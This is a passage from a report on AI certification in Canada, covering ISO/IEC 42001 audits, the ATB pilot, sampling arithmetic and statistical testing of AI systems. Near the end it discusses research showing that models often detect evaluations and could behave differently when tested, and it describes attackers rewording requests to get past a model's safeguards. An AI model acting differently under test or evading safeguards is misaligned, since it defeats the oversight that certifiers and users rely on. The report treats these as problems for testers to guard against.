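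The cost argument is strong. A large bank can hire a team to test models, but a credit union with eight branches can't. Starting in May 2027, the federal financial regulator's Guideline E-23 will require federally regulated institutions to manage the risks of their models, including those they buy. Abaniwonda objects that each institution will have to do this alone. Most credit unions are provincially regulated, but they have the same problem and fewer staff.

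Abaniwonda compares the service to the national measurement standards, which spare each laboratory from working out its own kilogram. But unlike a kilogram, an acceptable error rate depends on what the buyer does with the tool. A public service could share test files and skilled staff, but each buyer would still have to check its own use. Mathematical proof has a related limit, since somebody must first write down what good clinical advice is. And if the same service helped suppliers improve their products and then assessed them, it would be judging its own work. The lower tier looks well worth funding, with certification kept separate.

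Coutinho and Potts (2026), in *Building Trust through Governance*, want the certification programme to require UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment. The developer would identify an AI system's good and bad effects, plan how to prevent harm and involve the groups the system affects. These include people whom product tests tend to miss, such as a loan applicant who never sees the software. Canada already has an Algorithmic Impact Assessment for automated decisions, but it applies only to the federal government.

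A certifier can more easily confirm that a company did an assessment than judge whether it was honest. Many of a tool's effects also depend on the customer, so a supplier writing one assessment for forty credit unions would have to guess at much of it. Requiring an assessment for every product would mostly produce paperwork for low-risk tools. The requirement makes more sense for tools that affect things like credit, jobs or medical care, with the supplier and the customer each answering for the part they control.

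The firm BCF worries that the market will split into two tiers of AI products, "those approved by the Canadian government, and those on the outskirts", and points out that the strategy does not explain when a certificate would expire or be revoked. Two tiers are partly the purpose, since any useful mark separates products that someone has checked from products that nobody has. But the split does harm when good products lack the mark only because their makers can't pay. Open-source tools, which the government wants to promote, are an obvious case, because a volunteer project may have no one to sign the application and users can modify each copy. Lower fees for small suppliers would help, as would a rule against describing uncertified products as unsafe.

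### A draft scheme for a loan-advice tool

A hypothetical scheme for the credit union's tool shows how these choices fit together. The tool reads a member's file and drafts a letter explaining which loans the member could apply for and what each would cost. A loan officer checks the letter before sending it.

The certificate would cover the product, because the credit union mainly wants to know whether the letters are right. It would name the exact version, including the underlying model, the instructions given to it and the documents it uses. The certifier would also audit how the supplier handles changes, and could accept an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as part of the evidence to avoid some duplicate work. An accredited standards-writing organisation would own the scheme, with consumer groups and provincial regulators on its committee, so that neither suppliers nor the ministry control the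 rules.

The scope would cover personal and car loans, in English and French, with a human check. It would exclude approving loans and chatting directly with members. A case in the federal discussion paper shows why. In May 2026 a car dealership's chatbot, "Quinn", offered a Toronto man $27,162.79 for his car without disclosing that it was a chatbot. The dealership withdrew the offer and honoured it only after he went to the media. The scheme would therefore forbid any wording that commits the credit union to a loan.

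Letters would also have to state current rates and fees correctly, and the suggested loans should not change when only the member's name or sex changes. The certifier would test drafts before the loan officer corrects them, because human checking is a weak safeguard on its own. The discussion paper reports 132 Canadian court and tribunal decisions between January 2024 and March 2026 in which a party had cited a fictitious case. In 96 of them, the court or tribunal found or inferred that AI had invented the case.

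For rates and fees, the certifier would draw 300 files in each language from past applications, remove the names, and keep the files secret from the supplier. The tool would pass only if it made no errors. A tool with a true error rate of 1 per cent would have about a 5 per cent chance of passing (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). Splitting 300 files between the languages would support only a 2 per cent limit for each. The rule is harsh, because a tool that made one error per thousand letters would still fail about a quarter of the time in each language. A supplier could try again after fixing the fault, but only on new files and only once in six months, because with repeated attempts a bad tool would eventually pass by luck.

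To compare how the tool treats different members, the certifier would run pairs of files that differ only in name or sex. It would run each pair several times because the tool's answers vary even for the same file. The tool would fail if the loans it suggested differed consistently between the two files in a pair.

Changes would follow a plan agreed in advance. The supplier could update the rate sheet after an automatic check, since rates change too often for a slower review. It would have to repeat the full test before releasing a new model or new instructions, and submit a new application to add loan types or direct contact with members. To be eligible, the supplier would also need a contract that prohibits its model provider from changing the model without notice.

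Each quarter the certifier would check 60 letters drawn at random from credit unions using the tool. That is too few to detect a small decline, but if 5 per cent of letters had gone wrong, the sample would include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time. If even one letter had a wrong rate, the supplier would have ten working days to find and fix the cause. If it missed that deadline, the certifier would suspend the certificate and notify every customer. If the supplier hid a model change, the certifier would withdraw the certificate immediately.

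The mark would carry the version, the date and the words "drafts personal and car loan advice for staff review", with a link to a public register. It would not use the word "trustworthy", which covers far more than anyone had tested. Members could complain to the credit union and then to the certifier. Staff who had no part in the original decision would hear appeals.

The supplier would pay for certification and spread the cost across its customers. Each credit union would pay for its own short impact assessment, which would cover things the supplier cannot see, such as whether loan officers have enough time to read the letters before sending them.

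## Auditing an organisation against ISO/IEC 42001

The draft scheme for the loan-advice tool would accept an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate as part of its evidence. How much the certificate adds depends on what the standard requires and how much of it auditors can check in the days they spend with a company.

### What the standard requires

In an ordinary company, an AI management system consists mostly of people with assigned duties, regular reviews and a lot of documents. The Winnipeg company that ranks job applicants would start by setting the scope of its system. The scope might cover everything the company does with AI, or only the ranking product. If it leaves out the chatbot that support staff use, the auditors will not examine it. The standard permits a narrow scope, so a buyer should read the scope before anything else on the certificate.

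Next, top management approves an AI policy and gives people responsibility for carrying it out. The company then does two assessments that are easy to confuse. In the risk assessment, it identifies what could go wrong with its AI and compares each risk with its own criteria. In the impact assessment, it considers the consequences for individuals, groups and society. The results can differ. If the software ranks older applicants lower, those applicants lose interviews from the first day, even though the company might not lose a customer for years.

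The company then chooses controls to deal with what it finds. These are safeguards such as recording where training data came from. Annex A of the standard lists 38 controls under nine objectives. They cover AI policies, internal responsibilities, resources, impact assessment, the life cycle of AI systems, data, information for users and others, responsible use, and relations with suppliers and customers. The company doesn't have to adopt all 38, and it can add its own. But it must compare its choices with the list and write a statement of applicability, which gives the reason for including or leaving out each control. For instance, a company that only uses AI it has bought could probably leave out some of the controls on preparing training data.

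A buyer should ask for this statement, because the certificate does not list the exclusions. Tesseract Academy's *The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026), from a consultancy that sells checks of suppliers' AI claims, gives the same advice. Outsiders also have trouble studying the controls, because they have to buy the standard. Tesseract Academy found that secondary sources disagree about how many controls belong to several of the objectives. The US government publishes a free table linking its own AI risk framework to ISO/IEC 42001, but none of the table's 281 references is to an Annex A control. Most are to the corresponding guidance in Annex B, so a company has to link that guidance to the controls itself.

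Once the controls are running, the company monitors them, audits itself at planned intervals and reports the results to top management. When something goes wrong, it has to fix the fault and look for the cause. For example, if a release went out untested because the only tester was on holiday, the company could run the missed test and train a second tester to prevent a repeat.

The standard does not set a maximum error rate or a limit on acceptable risk. Two certified rivals could therefore accept very different risks to job applicants, as long as each follows its own criteria.

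### The audit and the three-year cycle

ISO/IEC 17021-1, the standard for certification bodies, splits the first audit into two stages. Stage 1 checks whether the company is ready for stage 2, the main audit. The auditors mostly review documents: the scope, the policy, the assessments and the statement of applicability. They also check that the company has planned and begun its internal audits and management reviews. If the impact assessment is a blank template, for example, the company can complete it before stage 2, though it may have to postpone that stage.

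In stage 2, the auditors look for evidence that staff do what the documents describe. An auditor might pick the March release of the ranking software and ask for the test results, the name of the person who approved it and the record of any complaints from applicants. She would then interview the person who approved the release and check the answers against the file. The auditors do not have time to do this for every release of every system, so they work from samples.

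Auditors record a nonconformity when the company has not met a requirement. A major nonconformity casts doubt on whether the management system works at all, for example if the company never assessed the impact of any of its products. A minor one is a smaller lapse, such as a single missing signature, although several against the same requirement can add up to a major one. Before issuing a certificate, the certification body must verify that the company has corrected every major nonconformity and accept its plan for the minor ones. If it cannot verify the major corrections within six months of the end of stage 2, it must repeat stage 2. Someone who took no part in the audit makes the final decision on certification.

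The certificate held by the Danish company Auditdata (2026) shows how these steps fit together. It refers to version 2 of the company's statement of applicability, dated 12 March 2026. The on-site audit ended on 2 April, the certification body made its decision on 9 April, and the first surveillance audit is due by 9 April 2027. The scope covers the use of AI to support software development, the operation and improvement of products, consulting services and internal processes. A clinic buying an AI product from Auditdata would still need to ask whether the auditors had looked at how the company developed that product's AI features.

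Certificates normally last three years, with a surveillance audit each year and a recertification audit at the end, according to the Swiss certification body SQS (*ISO/IEC 42001*). Surveillance audits are shorter than the first audit and do not cover everything, but they do look at complaints, major changes and what the company did about earlier nonconformities. Recertification covers the whole system again. A company that refuses a surveillance audit can expect the certification body to suspend its certificate.

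Amazon's cloud business, AWS, announced its certification in November 2024 and completed its first surveillance audit a year later with no findings. That is a good result, but it means only that the auditors found no unmet requirements in what they examined. The AI services could still have made serious mistakes that year.

### The SCC pilot at ATB Financial

SCC began preparing for such audits long before the standard was published. Between October 2020 and March 2021, it developed a prototype accreditation programme with $80,000 from a federal fund, according to the Regulators' Capacity Fund's *Using Conformity Assessment to Test AI*. The Centre for Regulatory Innovation's *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment* reports that more than 15 conformity assessment bodies took part. SCC still needed to try an assessment on a real company.

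ATB Financial, an Alberta financial institution with nearly 800,000 clients, agreed to be that company. The accounting firm EY, as the certification body, assessed ATB's management system against a draft of ISO/IEC 42001. In a separate part of the pilot, the Responsible AI Institute assessed one of ATB's AI systems against its own scheme. According to MacCoon's *Piloting conformity assessment for responsible AI*, the Standards Council of Canada (SCC) also formed an open committee for outside observers, many of whom were interested in later becoming certifiers or certified organisations. SCC's *AI accreditation pilot lessons learned report* (2024) gives the results of both parts.

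For the EY part, SCC wanted to measure whether working towards the standard made a difference. It chose to do this with the federal government's Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA), an online questionnaire from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat. ATB isn't a federal department and used the AIA only for the experiment.

In the AIA, points for answers about a system's purpose, its data and the people it affects add up to a raw impact score. Points for safeguards, such as consultation, data checks and ways to appeal, add up to a mitigation score. If the mitigation score reaches 80 per cent of the maximum, the tool takes 15 per cent off the raw score. The final score places the system in one of four impact levels, with stricter duties at higher levels.

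The effect of a rise in the mitigation score depends on where the rise starts and ends. Suppose a system has a raw score of 55 per cent, which is in level III (51 to 75 per cent). If its mitigation score rises from 75 to 82 per cent of the maximum, the final score drops to 55 × 0.85 = 46.75 per cent, which is in level II. If the mitigation score rises from 40 to 75 per cent, the final score doesn't change.

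ATB first completed the AIA. EY then used the draft standard and industry practice to draw up specific controls and a list of documents that would prove each one was in place. It compared these with what ATB was already doing and identified the gaps. After the assessment, ATB completed the AIA again, and its mitigation score had gone up. The Standards Council of Canada does not say by how much, and its public report refers readers to a fuller one that is available on request.

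ATB later made AI impact assessments mandatory. It also realised that it could use its existing staff feedback process to collect concerns about AI, an inexpensive improvement that other companies could copy.

### What EY and ATB found difficult

The hardest requirement to assess was whether ATB had a complete list of its AI models. In a company of that size, a team outside the usual data science groups may build a model, someone may download an open-source tool, or a vendor may add AI to accounting software the company has used for years. The staff who maintain the inventory may not hear about any of these. Nobody can assess the risks of a system they don't know about, so an incomplete list weakens most of the other controls.

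ATB also found it hard to make sure that suppliers developed AI responsibly, even though it already had policies for managing the risks of vendors' models. The standard binds only the company that seeks certification. If a vendor refuses a control, a large customer can threaten to leave, but a small one has to accept the vendor's terms or find another product.

EY and ATB also needed long discussions to work out what words in the draft, such as "organization" and "bias", covered. A system that suggests mortgages more often to customers of 35 than to customers of 80 is biased in one common technical sense, because it treats age groups differently, but many people would call it biased only if the difference was unfair. An auditor who applies the first meaning could raise a nonconformity that another auditor would not. Participants sent their comments through the Canadian mirror committee to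 the international committee, which could not include them in the final standard. SCC hopes that terminology standards and training will help.

It was sometimes unclear whether ATB had to produce all the evidence listed for a control or only some of it. EY also wondered how to judge a company that manages its older AI well but has only started on generative AI. The draft standard didn't settle this, and SCC planned to address it in further guidance.

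Some of the difficulties came from the pilot itself. The standard was published later than SCC had expected, so the participants worked towards requirements that could still change. They had to join the mirror committee to read the draft, which caused delays. EY faced another complication because accountants' professional code may conflict with the ISO rules for certifiers. Even with mature processes, it can take a medium-sized or large company significant effort to go through its records and prove that it complies.

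A year later, Sartoretto reported that SCC had used the pilot to tighten its expectations about evidence and update its assessor training. SCC had also concluded that ISO/IEC 42001 is "intentionally general" and that higher-risk uses need a sector scheme with testable criteria and rules for sampling. Food safety certification already uses schemes of this kind.

### The recommender system

For the other part of the pilot, ATB picked Next Best Conversation, a system that suggests to staff what they might discuss with a customer. The RAI Institute's *Responsible AI Certification Scheme Successfully Piloted with SCC, ATB and FAIRLY AI* describes three steps, which took place in 2023. The institute first adapted its scheme to this use, with help from subject experts. ATB then answered the questions and sent supporting documents, while the company Fairly AI helped test controls that needed special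 expertise. Finally, the institute scored the answers and gave the system a provisional certification.

The scheme had about 100 questions, and the institute changed or removed around five of them because of the pilot. That so few changed is encouraging for the scheme's wording, but one recommender system can't test all of it. Some requirements didn't apply to the system, and the institute adjusted the required scores because it considered the system low-risk. ATB had chosen the recommender partly because it affects customers directly and is prone to ethical and reputational risks. Both descriptions may be fair, since a member of staff stands between the software and the customer. But the risk rating determines the score the system needs, so a scheme should set the rule for that rating before anyone sees the answers.

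ATB also found it hard to tell which requirements applied to the organisation and which to the system. The two assessments overlap in places, so a company that wants both certificates could end up documenting the same thing twice.

The institute was not very independent. It owned the scheme, adapted it to the system, scored the evidence and issued the certification. ATB was one of its members and had built its responsible AI practice with the institute's support. The institute did refuse to coach ATB during the assessment. The Standards Council of Canada acknowledges that the scheme had no formal auditor and that trained assessors would improve the process. These arrangements are acceptable for trying out a questionnaire, but a buyer should give the provisional certification little weight as evidence about the recommender. Neither organisation's public account gives any figures on how well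 the recommender's suggestions worked.

### How far to trust the pilot's results

The rise in the mitigation score is the pilot's only measured sign that ISO/IEC 42001 improves anything, and it is weak evidence. The pilot covered one company and had no comparison group. ATB might have improved anyway, because it was already investing in AI governance and many banks were thinking hard about generative AI in 2023. Its staff had also seen the questionnaire before, so they may have been better at finding evidence for favourable answers the second time.

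Using the AIA as the measure made an increase even more likely, because its questions on safeguards and the controls in ISO/IEC 42001 cover many of the same things, such as having a documented process for checking data. A company that spends months documenting its processes should therefore score better. That improvement has some value, but it does not show that customers were any safer. The Standards Council of Canada is careful in one place, where it refers to a "potential link" between certification and better management of risk.

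EY also had an unusual role, because it helped to design the controls and then assessed ATB against them, which gave it a reason to see the controls as adequate. SCC acknowledges that a certification body would normally only assess the client, not help it to comply. In real audits, ISO/IEC 17021-1 and its AI companion, ISO/IEC 42006, forbid doing both. NABCB's *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist that India's accreditation body uses for certifiers, repeats that certifiers may not give AI management consulting to clients they certify.

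SCC suggests that certification may give small and medium-sized AI companies a helpful baseline. This is plausible, but the pilot did not include such a company. ATB had financial regulators, internal auditors and a team that already reviewed its models independently. A start-up with twelve employees might struggle much more than ATB with most of the process, although it might find the inventory much easier.

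The practical findings are more reliable than the score because they do not depend on a comparison. If a well-organised financial institution cannot be sure it knows about all its AI, other large companies probably have the same problem. The pilot produced useful lessons, which is why SCC called it a success.

SCC also proposes to reuse the before-and-after method for other draft standards. It would be better to recruit perhaps ten companies and have half of them start six months later, so that the late starters serve as a comparison. Someone outside the companies should do the scoring, and SCC should publish the scores. It would also help to count something other than paperwork, such as the number of AI systems found that were missing from the inventory.

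### Drawing six systems from forty

Sampling limits what even a well-run audit can find. Suppose a company has 40 AI systems, and 4 of them are uncontrolled, meaning that nobody has assessed their risks or taken responsibility for them. An auditor picks 6 of the 40 at random. The chance that the first one is properly controlled is 36 in 40. If it is, there are 35 controlled systems among the remaining 39, and so on. The chance of picking six controlled systems in a row is:

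36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 × 33/37 × 32/36 × 31/35 ≈ 0.51

So the auditor has about a 51 per cent chance of missing all four, even though one system in ten has no controls. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one, she would need to examine 17 systems, which few clients would want to pay for.

Auditors can improve their chances of finding uncontrolled systems by sampling more heavily from those that seem riskier. Suppose ten of the systems seem riskier than the rest because they are new, came from outside suppliers or belong to departments with little experience of AI. The auditor draws five of her six from this group and one from the other 30. If three of the four uncontrolled systems are in the risky group, her chance of missing all four falls from about half to about 8 per cent (21/252 × 29/30), with the same amount of work.

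This depends on her being right about the risks. If all four uncontrolled systems are among the 30 that looked safe, she has an 87 per cent chance of missing them, much higher than with a purely random sample, so it is sensible to choose some of the sample at random. Risk-based sampling also has an advantage that the percentages don't measure, since an uncontrolled system that screens job applicants matters more than one that sorts meeting notes.

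Later audits also help. If the auditor examines six more systems at each of the two surveillance audits, she will have covered 18 of the 40. The chance that she has still missed all four falls to 8 per cent, assuming the company's systems stay the same. But surveillance audits are usually shorter, and covering 18 systems would take two years. By then the company could easily have replaced half of its systems.

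All of these figures assume that the auditor samples from a complete list. The ATB pilot suggests that this is the weakest assumption, and uncontrolled systems are the most likely to be missing from the list. If the company's inventory contains only the 36 controlled systems, the auditor will miss the other four however she samples. She could look for missing systems by comparing the inventory with software invoices and with what staff in a few departments say they use. Spending an hour on the purchasing records may be more useful than examining a seventh system.

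### What a certificate covers, and who holds one

Even a perfect audit would not show how well or how safely a particular model performs. AWS's certificate covers four named services, including Amazon Transcribe, which turns speech into text. A court that wants to use Transcribe for hearings would need test results to learn how many words it gets wrong and whether it does worse with some accents. Auditdata's certificate states that it does not authorise the labelling of products, processes or services.

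A certificate does not prove that a company is obeying the law. The German certification body TÜV NORD tells customers that certification does not automatically mean they meet all legal requirements. The EU, for example, has a separate standard, EN 18286, for the quality management that its AI Act requires.

A reliable count of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates is hard to find. BSI (2026), which issues them, wrote in April 2026 that only a small number of organisations had been certified. The ISO Survey, a worldwide count of accredited certificates, first included ISO/IEC 42001 in its 2025 edition. Global ACI's *ISO Survey 2025* (2026), an announcement from the international association of accreditation bodies, reports 1,611,729 valid ISO 9001 certificates at the end of 2025 but gives no figure for ISO/IEC 42001. Tesseract Academy found that the international database of certificates does not let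 users list them by certification body, which makes it hard to build a count from the database.

There is no clear count of certificates in Canada, but companies have been announcing them. KPMG (2026) said in August that its Canadian firm had been certified and could now share the experience with clients facing the same questions. In an accompanying interview, KPMG (2026) describes certification as independent validation that the management system "operates within its defined scope". That description is accurate and more modest than much of the marketing for AI certificates. Toronto's Altus Group, which sells data and software for commercial real estate, followed in October. It hopes the certificate will help it stand out in a crowded AI market, according to TechNX's *Altus Group secures international certification for responsible AI use* (2026).

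## Testing an AI system against a standard

Before using Amazon Transcribe, a court would want test results, and these have to come from running the software on recordings of hearings. Companies routinely test their AI systems, but a test that helps a developer find faults may not be rigorous enough to support a certificate.

### What a certifier needs from a test

The test has to measure a defined property, because "accurate" can mean many things. For software that turns speech into text, the usual measure is the word error rate. The tester counts the wrong, missing and added words and divides the total by the number of words in the correct transcript. If the software's transcript of a 1,000-word hearing has 40 wrong words, 15 missing and 5 added, the rate is 60/1,000, or 6 per cent.

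Someone also has to show that the method measures what the buyer cares about. Laboratories call this validation. The word error rate treats all words alike, so dropping "not" from "not guilty" counts the same as dropping "um". A court would probably want a separate count of errors in names, numbers and negatives.

The results must be repeatable, so that a second laboratory following the same instructions gets nearly the same figure. The report should also state the uncertainty, since a different set of recordings would give a slightly different error rate.

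Finally, a certifier needs a pass threshold and a rule for close results. Suppose the limit is 5 per cent and the laboratory measures 4.8 per cent, plus or minus half a percentage point. The software passes if only the measured figure counts, but fails if the whole range must be under the limit. Either rule can be reasonable, as long as the scheme owner chooses one before anyone sees the result.

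### What ISO/IEC 17025 demands of a laboratory

ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires them to be impartial and to have competent staff and suitable equipment. Before using a published method, a laboratory must confirm that it can perform it properly. It must validate any method it develops or changes. It must also evaluate the uncertainty of its measurements, keep records that would let someone repeat the test, and compare its results with those of other laboratories where it can. When a laboratory reports a pass or fail, it must base that result on a stated decision rule. The results apply only to the items tested.

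Most of that list also applies to software, since nothing in it is specific to kettles or steel beams. However, an AI system is harder to keep unchanged during a test. A laboratory can lock away a kettle, but it can often reach an AI system only over the internet, where the supplier could change it halfway through the test. The laboratory therefore has to record the exact version, the settings, the instructions given to the model and any tools or documents connected to it. It also needs the supplier's agreement not to change any of these until the test is over.

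An AI laboratory also uses different equipment, mainly an answer key and the people or AI models that mark the answers. It can have two experts mark the same answers separately and report how often they agree. If it uses another AI model to mark the answers, which is much cheaper, it should compare a sample of the marks with human ones, and do so again whenever the marking model changes.

### The test standards so far

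ISO/IEC 42119 is the main international series on testing AI. ISO (2025) published part 2, the overview, in November 2025. Part 2 adapts an older set of software testing standards to AI and bases the choice of tests on the risks. Its final draft, which ISO (2025) put to a vote that summer, has chapters on finding risks and on testing data and models, and an example risk assessment. The more specialised parts of the series are unfinished.

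| Document | Subject | Latest stage |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | Overview of testing AI systems | Published November 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-3 | Verification and validation, including simulation and mathematical proof | Final draft, February 2026 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Red teaming (testers act as attackers) | Early project, registered April 2025 |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Generative AI that answers text with text | Early project with a working draft |
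| ISO/IEC 25059 | Quality characteristics of AI systems | Published 2023; vote on second edition closed |
| ISO/IEC 25058 | How to evaluate those characteristics | Published 2024 as a specification; new edition will add measures |
| ISO/IEC 4213 | Performance at sorting, predicting and recommending | Specification from 2022; draft of a full standard, May 2026 |
| ISO/IEC 24029-2 | Robustness, by mathematical proof | Published 2023 |
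| ISO/IEC 24029-3 | Robustness, by statistical tests | Draft; vote closed |
| ISO/IEC TS 12791 | Treating unwanted bias | Published October 2024 |

ISO/IEC 25059 is mainly a checklist of things to measure in an AI system, including correctness, robustness, transparency and whether people can control the system and step in (ISO, 2024). It changes the usual definition of correctness to allow for mistakes, because AI systems "do not usually provide functional correctness in all observed circumstances" (quoted in arc42, *ISO/IEC 25059*).

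ISO (2022) gives more practical guidance in its specification on performance, warning that accuracy alone can mislead when one group is much larger than another. Suppose 30 of 1,000 emergency patients are urgent. Software that marks everyone as non-urgent is 97 per cent accurate but misses all 30. A better measure for a hospital is recall, the share of urgent patients that the software finds, which here is zero. The specification also describes statistical tests for whether one model really performs better than another. The draft that will replace it extends the methods to recommender systems and to systems that predict a number.

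The 2024 specification on bias covers systems that sort or predict, so it is of little use for testing a chatbot. Europe's standards bodies are drafting their own standard. According to *prEN 18283:2026* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards body DIN, the November draft deals with bias that the provider and the deployer do not want "according to their specification of the AI system". That wording gives a tester something definite to check, but if a bank's specification doesn't mention age, a test based on it might not cover age either.

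Few pass marks exist for testing an AI system against a standard. AI Standards Hub's *Quality evaluation guidelines for AI systems* describes a proposed guide that "does not state exact metrics and thresholds", so the certification scheme has to set them.

### How the robustness draft would work

The draft of ISO/IEC 24029-3 shows how far a standard can go without a number. Robustness means that a system keeps performing well when conditions get worse. The draft, which ISO (2025) dated 8 December 2025, offers three measures that can lead to a verdict:

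- the drop in performance between normal and difficult conditions, such as clear speech and speech with background noise;
- the share of test cases that fail after a specific change, such as a typing error;
- the estimated probability that the system fails somewhere in the range of inputs it is meant to handle.

It describes two more technical measures as well, but advises testers to use those only for comparing models.

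The organisation must set a threshold for each of the three before the assessment and justify it in writing. Each threshold must take into account the task, the use and existing good practice. The draft does not specify any thresholds.

A tester could apply one of the draft's examples to software that reads a nurse's notes and ranks patients by urgency. The tester would take 1,000 notes, randomly swap neighbouring letters to imitate typing errors, and count how often the urgency level changes. If it changed in 18 notes, the failure rate would be 1.8 per cent. The software would be robust if the supplier had chosen a limit of 2 per cent, but not if it had chosen 1 per cent. Because the supplier chooses the limit, two hospitals could get software reported as "robust" with quite different failure rates.

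The draft also compares the measured rate with the limit without requiring a margin for chance. Software that really fails on 2.5 per cent of such notes would have about a 13 per cent chance of scoring below 2 per cent in a test of 1,000 notes. With 100 notes, the chance rises to 28 per cent. A scheme that uses this standard should therefore set a minimum sample size and require the upper end of the uncertainty range to be below the limit.

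Most of the draft's strict requirements concern data. The normal test data must represent the intended use, and the tester must document where all the data came from. After launch, someone must keep collecting data from real use and check it against the same thresholds, more often if the risks are higher. If the system keeps learning, the tester must check each update on both old and new data, because the system can get better at new cases while getting worse at old ones.

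Mathematical proof can sometimes replace sampling. The published part of the series, ISO (2023), explains how to prove that small changes to an input will not change the result. An attempted proof may instead produce a counterexample or be inconclusive. A proof covers every input in a defined range, which no sample can do. That range is much easier to define for the brightness of an X-ray than for the ways a patient might describe chest pain.

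### What 300 clean cases show

The draft scheme for the loan-advice tool required 300 files without an error because of some simple arithmetic. If a system fails in a share p of cases, the chance that n independent cases all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 per cent and solving for p gives the upper bound on the failure rate, with 95 per cent confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

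If a system passes all 300 test cases, the upper bound on its failure rate is just under 1 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. This means that a system with a failure rate at or above that bound would pass all 300 cases at most 5 times in 100.

At 100,000 uses a month, a failure rate below 1 per cent still allows up to 1,000 failures a month. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, or one failure a month, would take about 300,000 test cases without a failure. If an expert needs five minutes to check each case, that is 25,000 hours, or more than twelve years of full-time work for one person. Automatic marking costs far less, but a marker that wrongly accepts one bad answer in a hundred could still miss most of the rare failures the test is meant to detect, if those are the answers it is most likely to mark wrongly.

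If the system fails once, the tester needs about 475 cases instead of 300 to show a failure rate below 1 per cent. Stopping the test, fixing that one case and reporting 300 cases with no failures would be cheating, and it would be hard to spot in a report that gave only the final score.

The cases have to be independent too. Suppose a laboratory writes 30 loan applications and rewords each ten times. If the tool treats all ten versions alike, the laboratory has effectively tested only 30 cases, and the bound is nearly 10 per cent.

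The assumption that fails most often is that the test cases resemble real use. Suppose all the test files are typed applications, but a tenth of the real ones are scans of handwritten forms, and the tool misreads 8 per cent of those. At 100,000 uses a month, that makes 800 failures (100,000 × 0.1 × 0.08), even if the tool never misreads a typed application. Testing 300,000 typed files without an error could give a very precise estimate of the failure rate for typed applications, but it would not reveal the problem with handwritten ones.

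The way a system is used also changes after testing. The robustness draft gives the example of speech recognition designed for equal numbers of men and women. If 80 per cent of the actual speakers are men, overall performance can differ from the test result even though the software has not changed. The cheapest protection is to draw test cases from the customer's own records and draw new ones every few months. A new product has no such records, which is a good reason to issue its first certificate for only a short period.

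### Chatbots and agents

These methods work best on a system that does one task. Nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model, so no sample can represent them. For example, a laboratory can test how well such a model summarises medical letters in English, but the result is little evidence of how well it gives tax advice in French.

An AI system can also answer the same question differently from one run to the next. If a prompt leads to a harmful answer in 5 per cent of runs, there is about a 60 per cent chance that ten runs will produce no harmful answer (0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60). Testers need to repeat each prompt, but they should not count the repeats as separate cases, because they learn almost nothing about other questions by running one question 300 times.

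Agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, such as booking travel or editing files, are even harder to test. If an agent gets each step right 99 per cent of the time and never corrects itself, it completes a 50-step task without a mistake only about 61 per cent of the time. One wrong step can also lead the agent into situations that the tester never tried. The robustness draft warns that a test can miss some of the paths to a bad outcome. It recommends using statistical methods on sequences of actions only when the range of possible outputs is small enough, and that range is enormous for an agent that writes text and runs programs.

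A model's training data may also have included the test questions. The 2022 performance specification tells testers to limit such leakage, but a buyer usually can't inspect the training data of a large model. Keeping the questions secret helps, but a laboratory reveals them to the supplier if it sends them to the supplier's servers. The laboratory can have the supplier agree by contract not to keep the questions, but it is better to run the model on the laboratory's own computers.

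A model might also recognise that someone is testing it. Needham, Edkins, Pimpale and colleagues examined this in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), using 1,000 transcripts from tests and from real use. Given one transcript of each kind, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83 per cent of the time, compared with 92 per cent for the human baseline. This does not prove that the model behaved differently when it recognised a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because the company had programmed them to run cleaner in the laboratory, and a model could learn to behave differently in tests without anyone planning it. Tests built from real user sessions are harder to recognise, and a certifier can compare their results with how the model behaves in everyday use.

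Careless test design may be just as common a problem. Bean, Kearns, Romanou and colleagues reviewed 445 tests of language models for *Measuring what Matters* (2025) and found that only 16 per cent used statistical methods to compare models. Many of those tests were research tools not meant for certification, but a certifier who borrows a popular test should not assume that its designers have validated it.

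Frequent updates add to all of these difficulties, since even a good result describes only the version in the test.

### Severe risks

Random samples measure the risk of accidents much better than the risk of attacks. A loan tool makes mistakes about as often as it receives the applications that cause them, but someone who wants help breaking into a hospital's network will keep rewording the request until it works. Suppose one wording in 1,000 gets past a model's safeguards. A test of 300 random wordings would miss the weakness 74 per cent of the time, while an attacker who tried 3,000 would have a 95 per cent chance of getting through.

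Red teaming suits this problem better because the testers search for weak spots as an attacker would. The planned part 7 of the 42119 series covers how to choose the objectives, identify possible attacks and run the exercise. The testing company SGS expects it to deal with misuse as well as security (*Announcing the ISO/IEC 42119 Series*, 2026). Part 8, on generative AI, will also use red teaming and treats safety as part of quality. The standards are therefore starting to cover severe risks, but they mainly describe how to look for them. Neither part's scope sets a limit on how much help an AI system may give with a cyberattack.

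A standards committee would struggle to set that limit, because it depends on what attackers can already do without the model, how well defenders are prepared, and sometimes on classified information. A test that finds no problems is also hard to interpret, because the testers may have been less skilled or less patient than a real attacker. Publishing the full test would help attackers and any supplier who wanted to train a model to pass it.

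Government AI safety institutes have taken on much of this work. They study dangerous abilities, build tests for them and examine leading models, sometimes before release under agreements with the developers. Britain's AI Security Institute is the best known. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, belongs to the federal agency that also publishes the US AI risk framework, so its research can quickly inform guidance. Several countries' institutes, including Canada's, have run joint tests, largely to learn how much a test's results depend on the way each team sets it up.

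The Canadian AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 with $50 million over five years. In "AI for All", ISED promises $50 million to "expand the capabilities" of the institute, which suggests new money, though that line of the strategy gives no spending period. The institute is to track emerging risks, do technical research and carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models". It will have to judge how much to disclose, since a test for cyberattack skills can't be fully transparent. It could publish the method, the amount of effort put into the test and the overall result while keeping the questions secret.

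In the strategy, the government separately promises to work with frontier AI companies to protect Canadians and critical systems from cyber and national security threats. The strategy does not describe any power to make a company hand over a model. Without that power, the institute would depend on companies' cooperation for anything it can't test through a public service, which is a serious limit for a body meant to check them.

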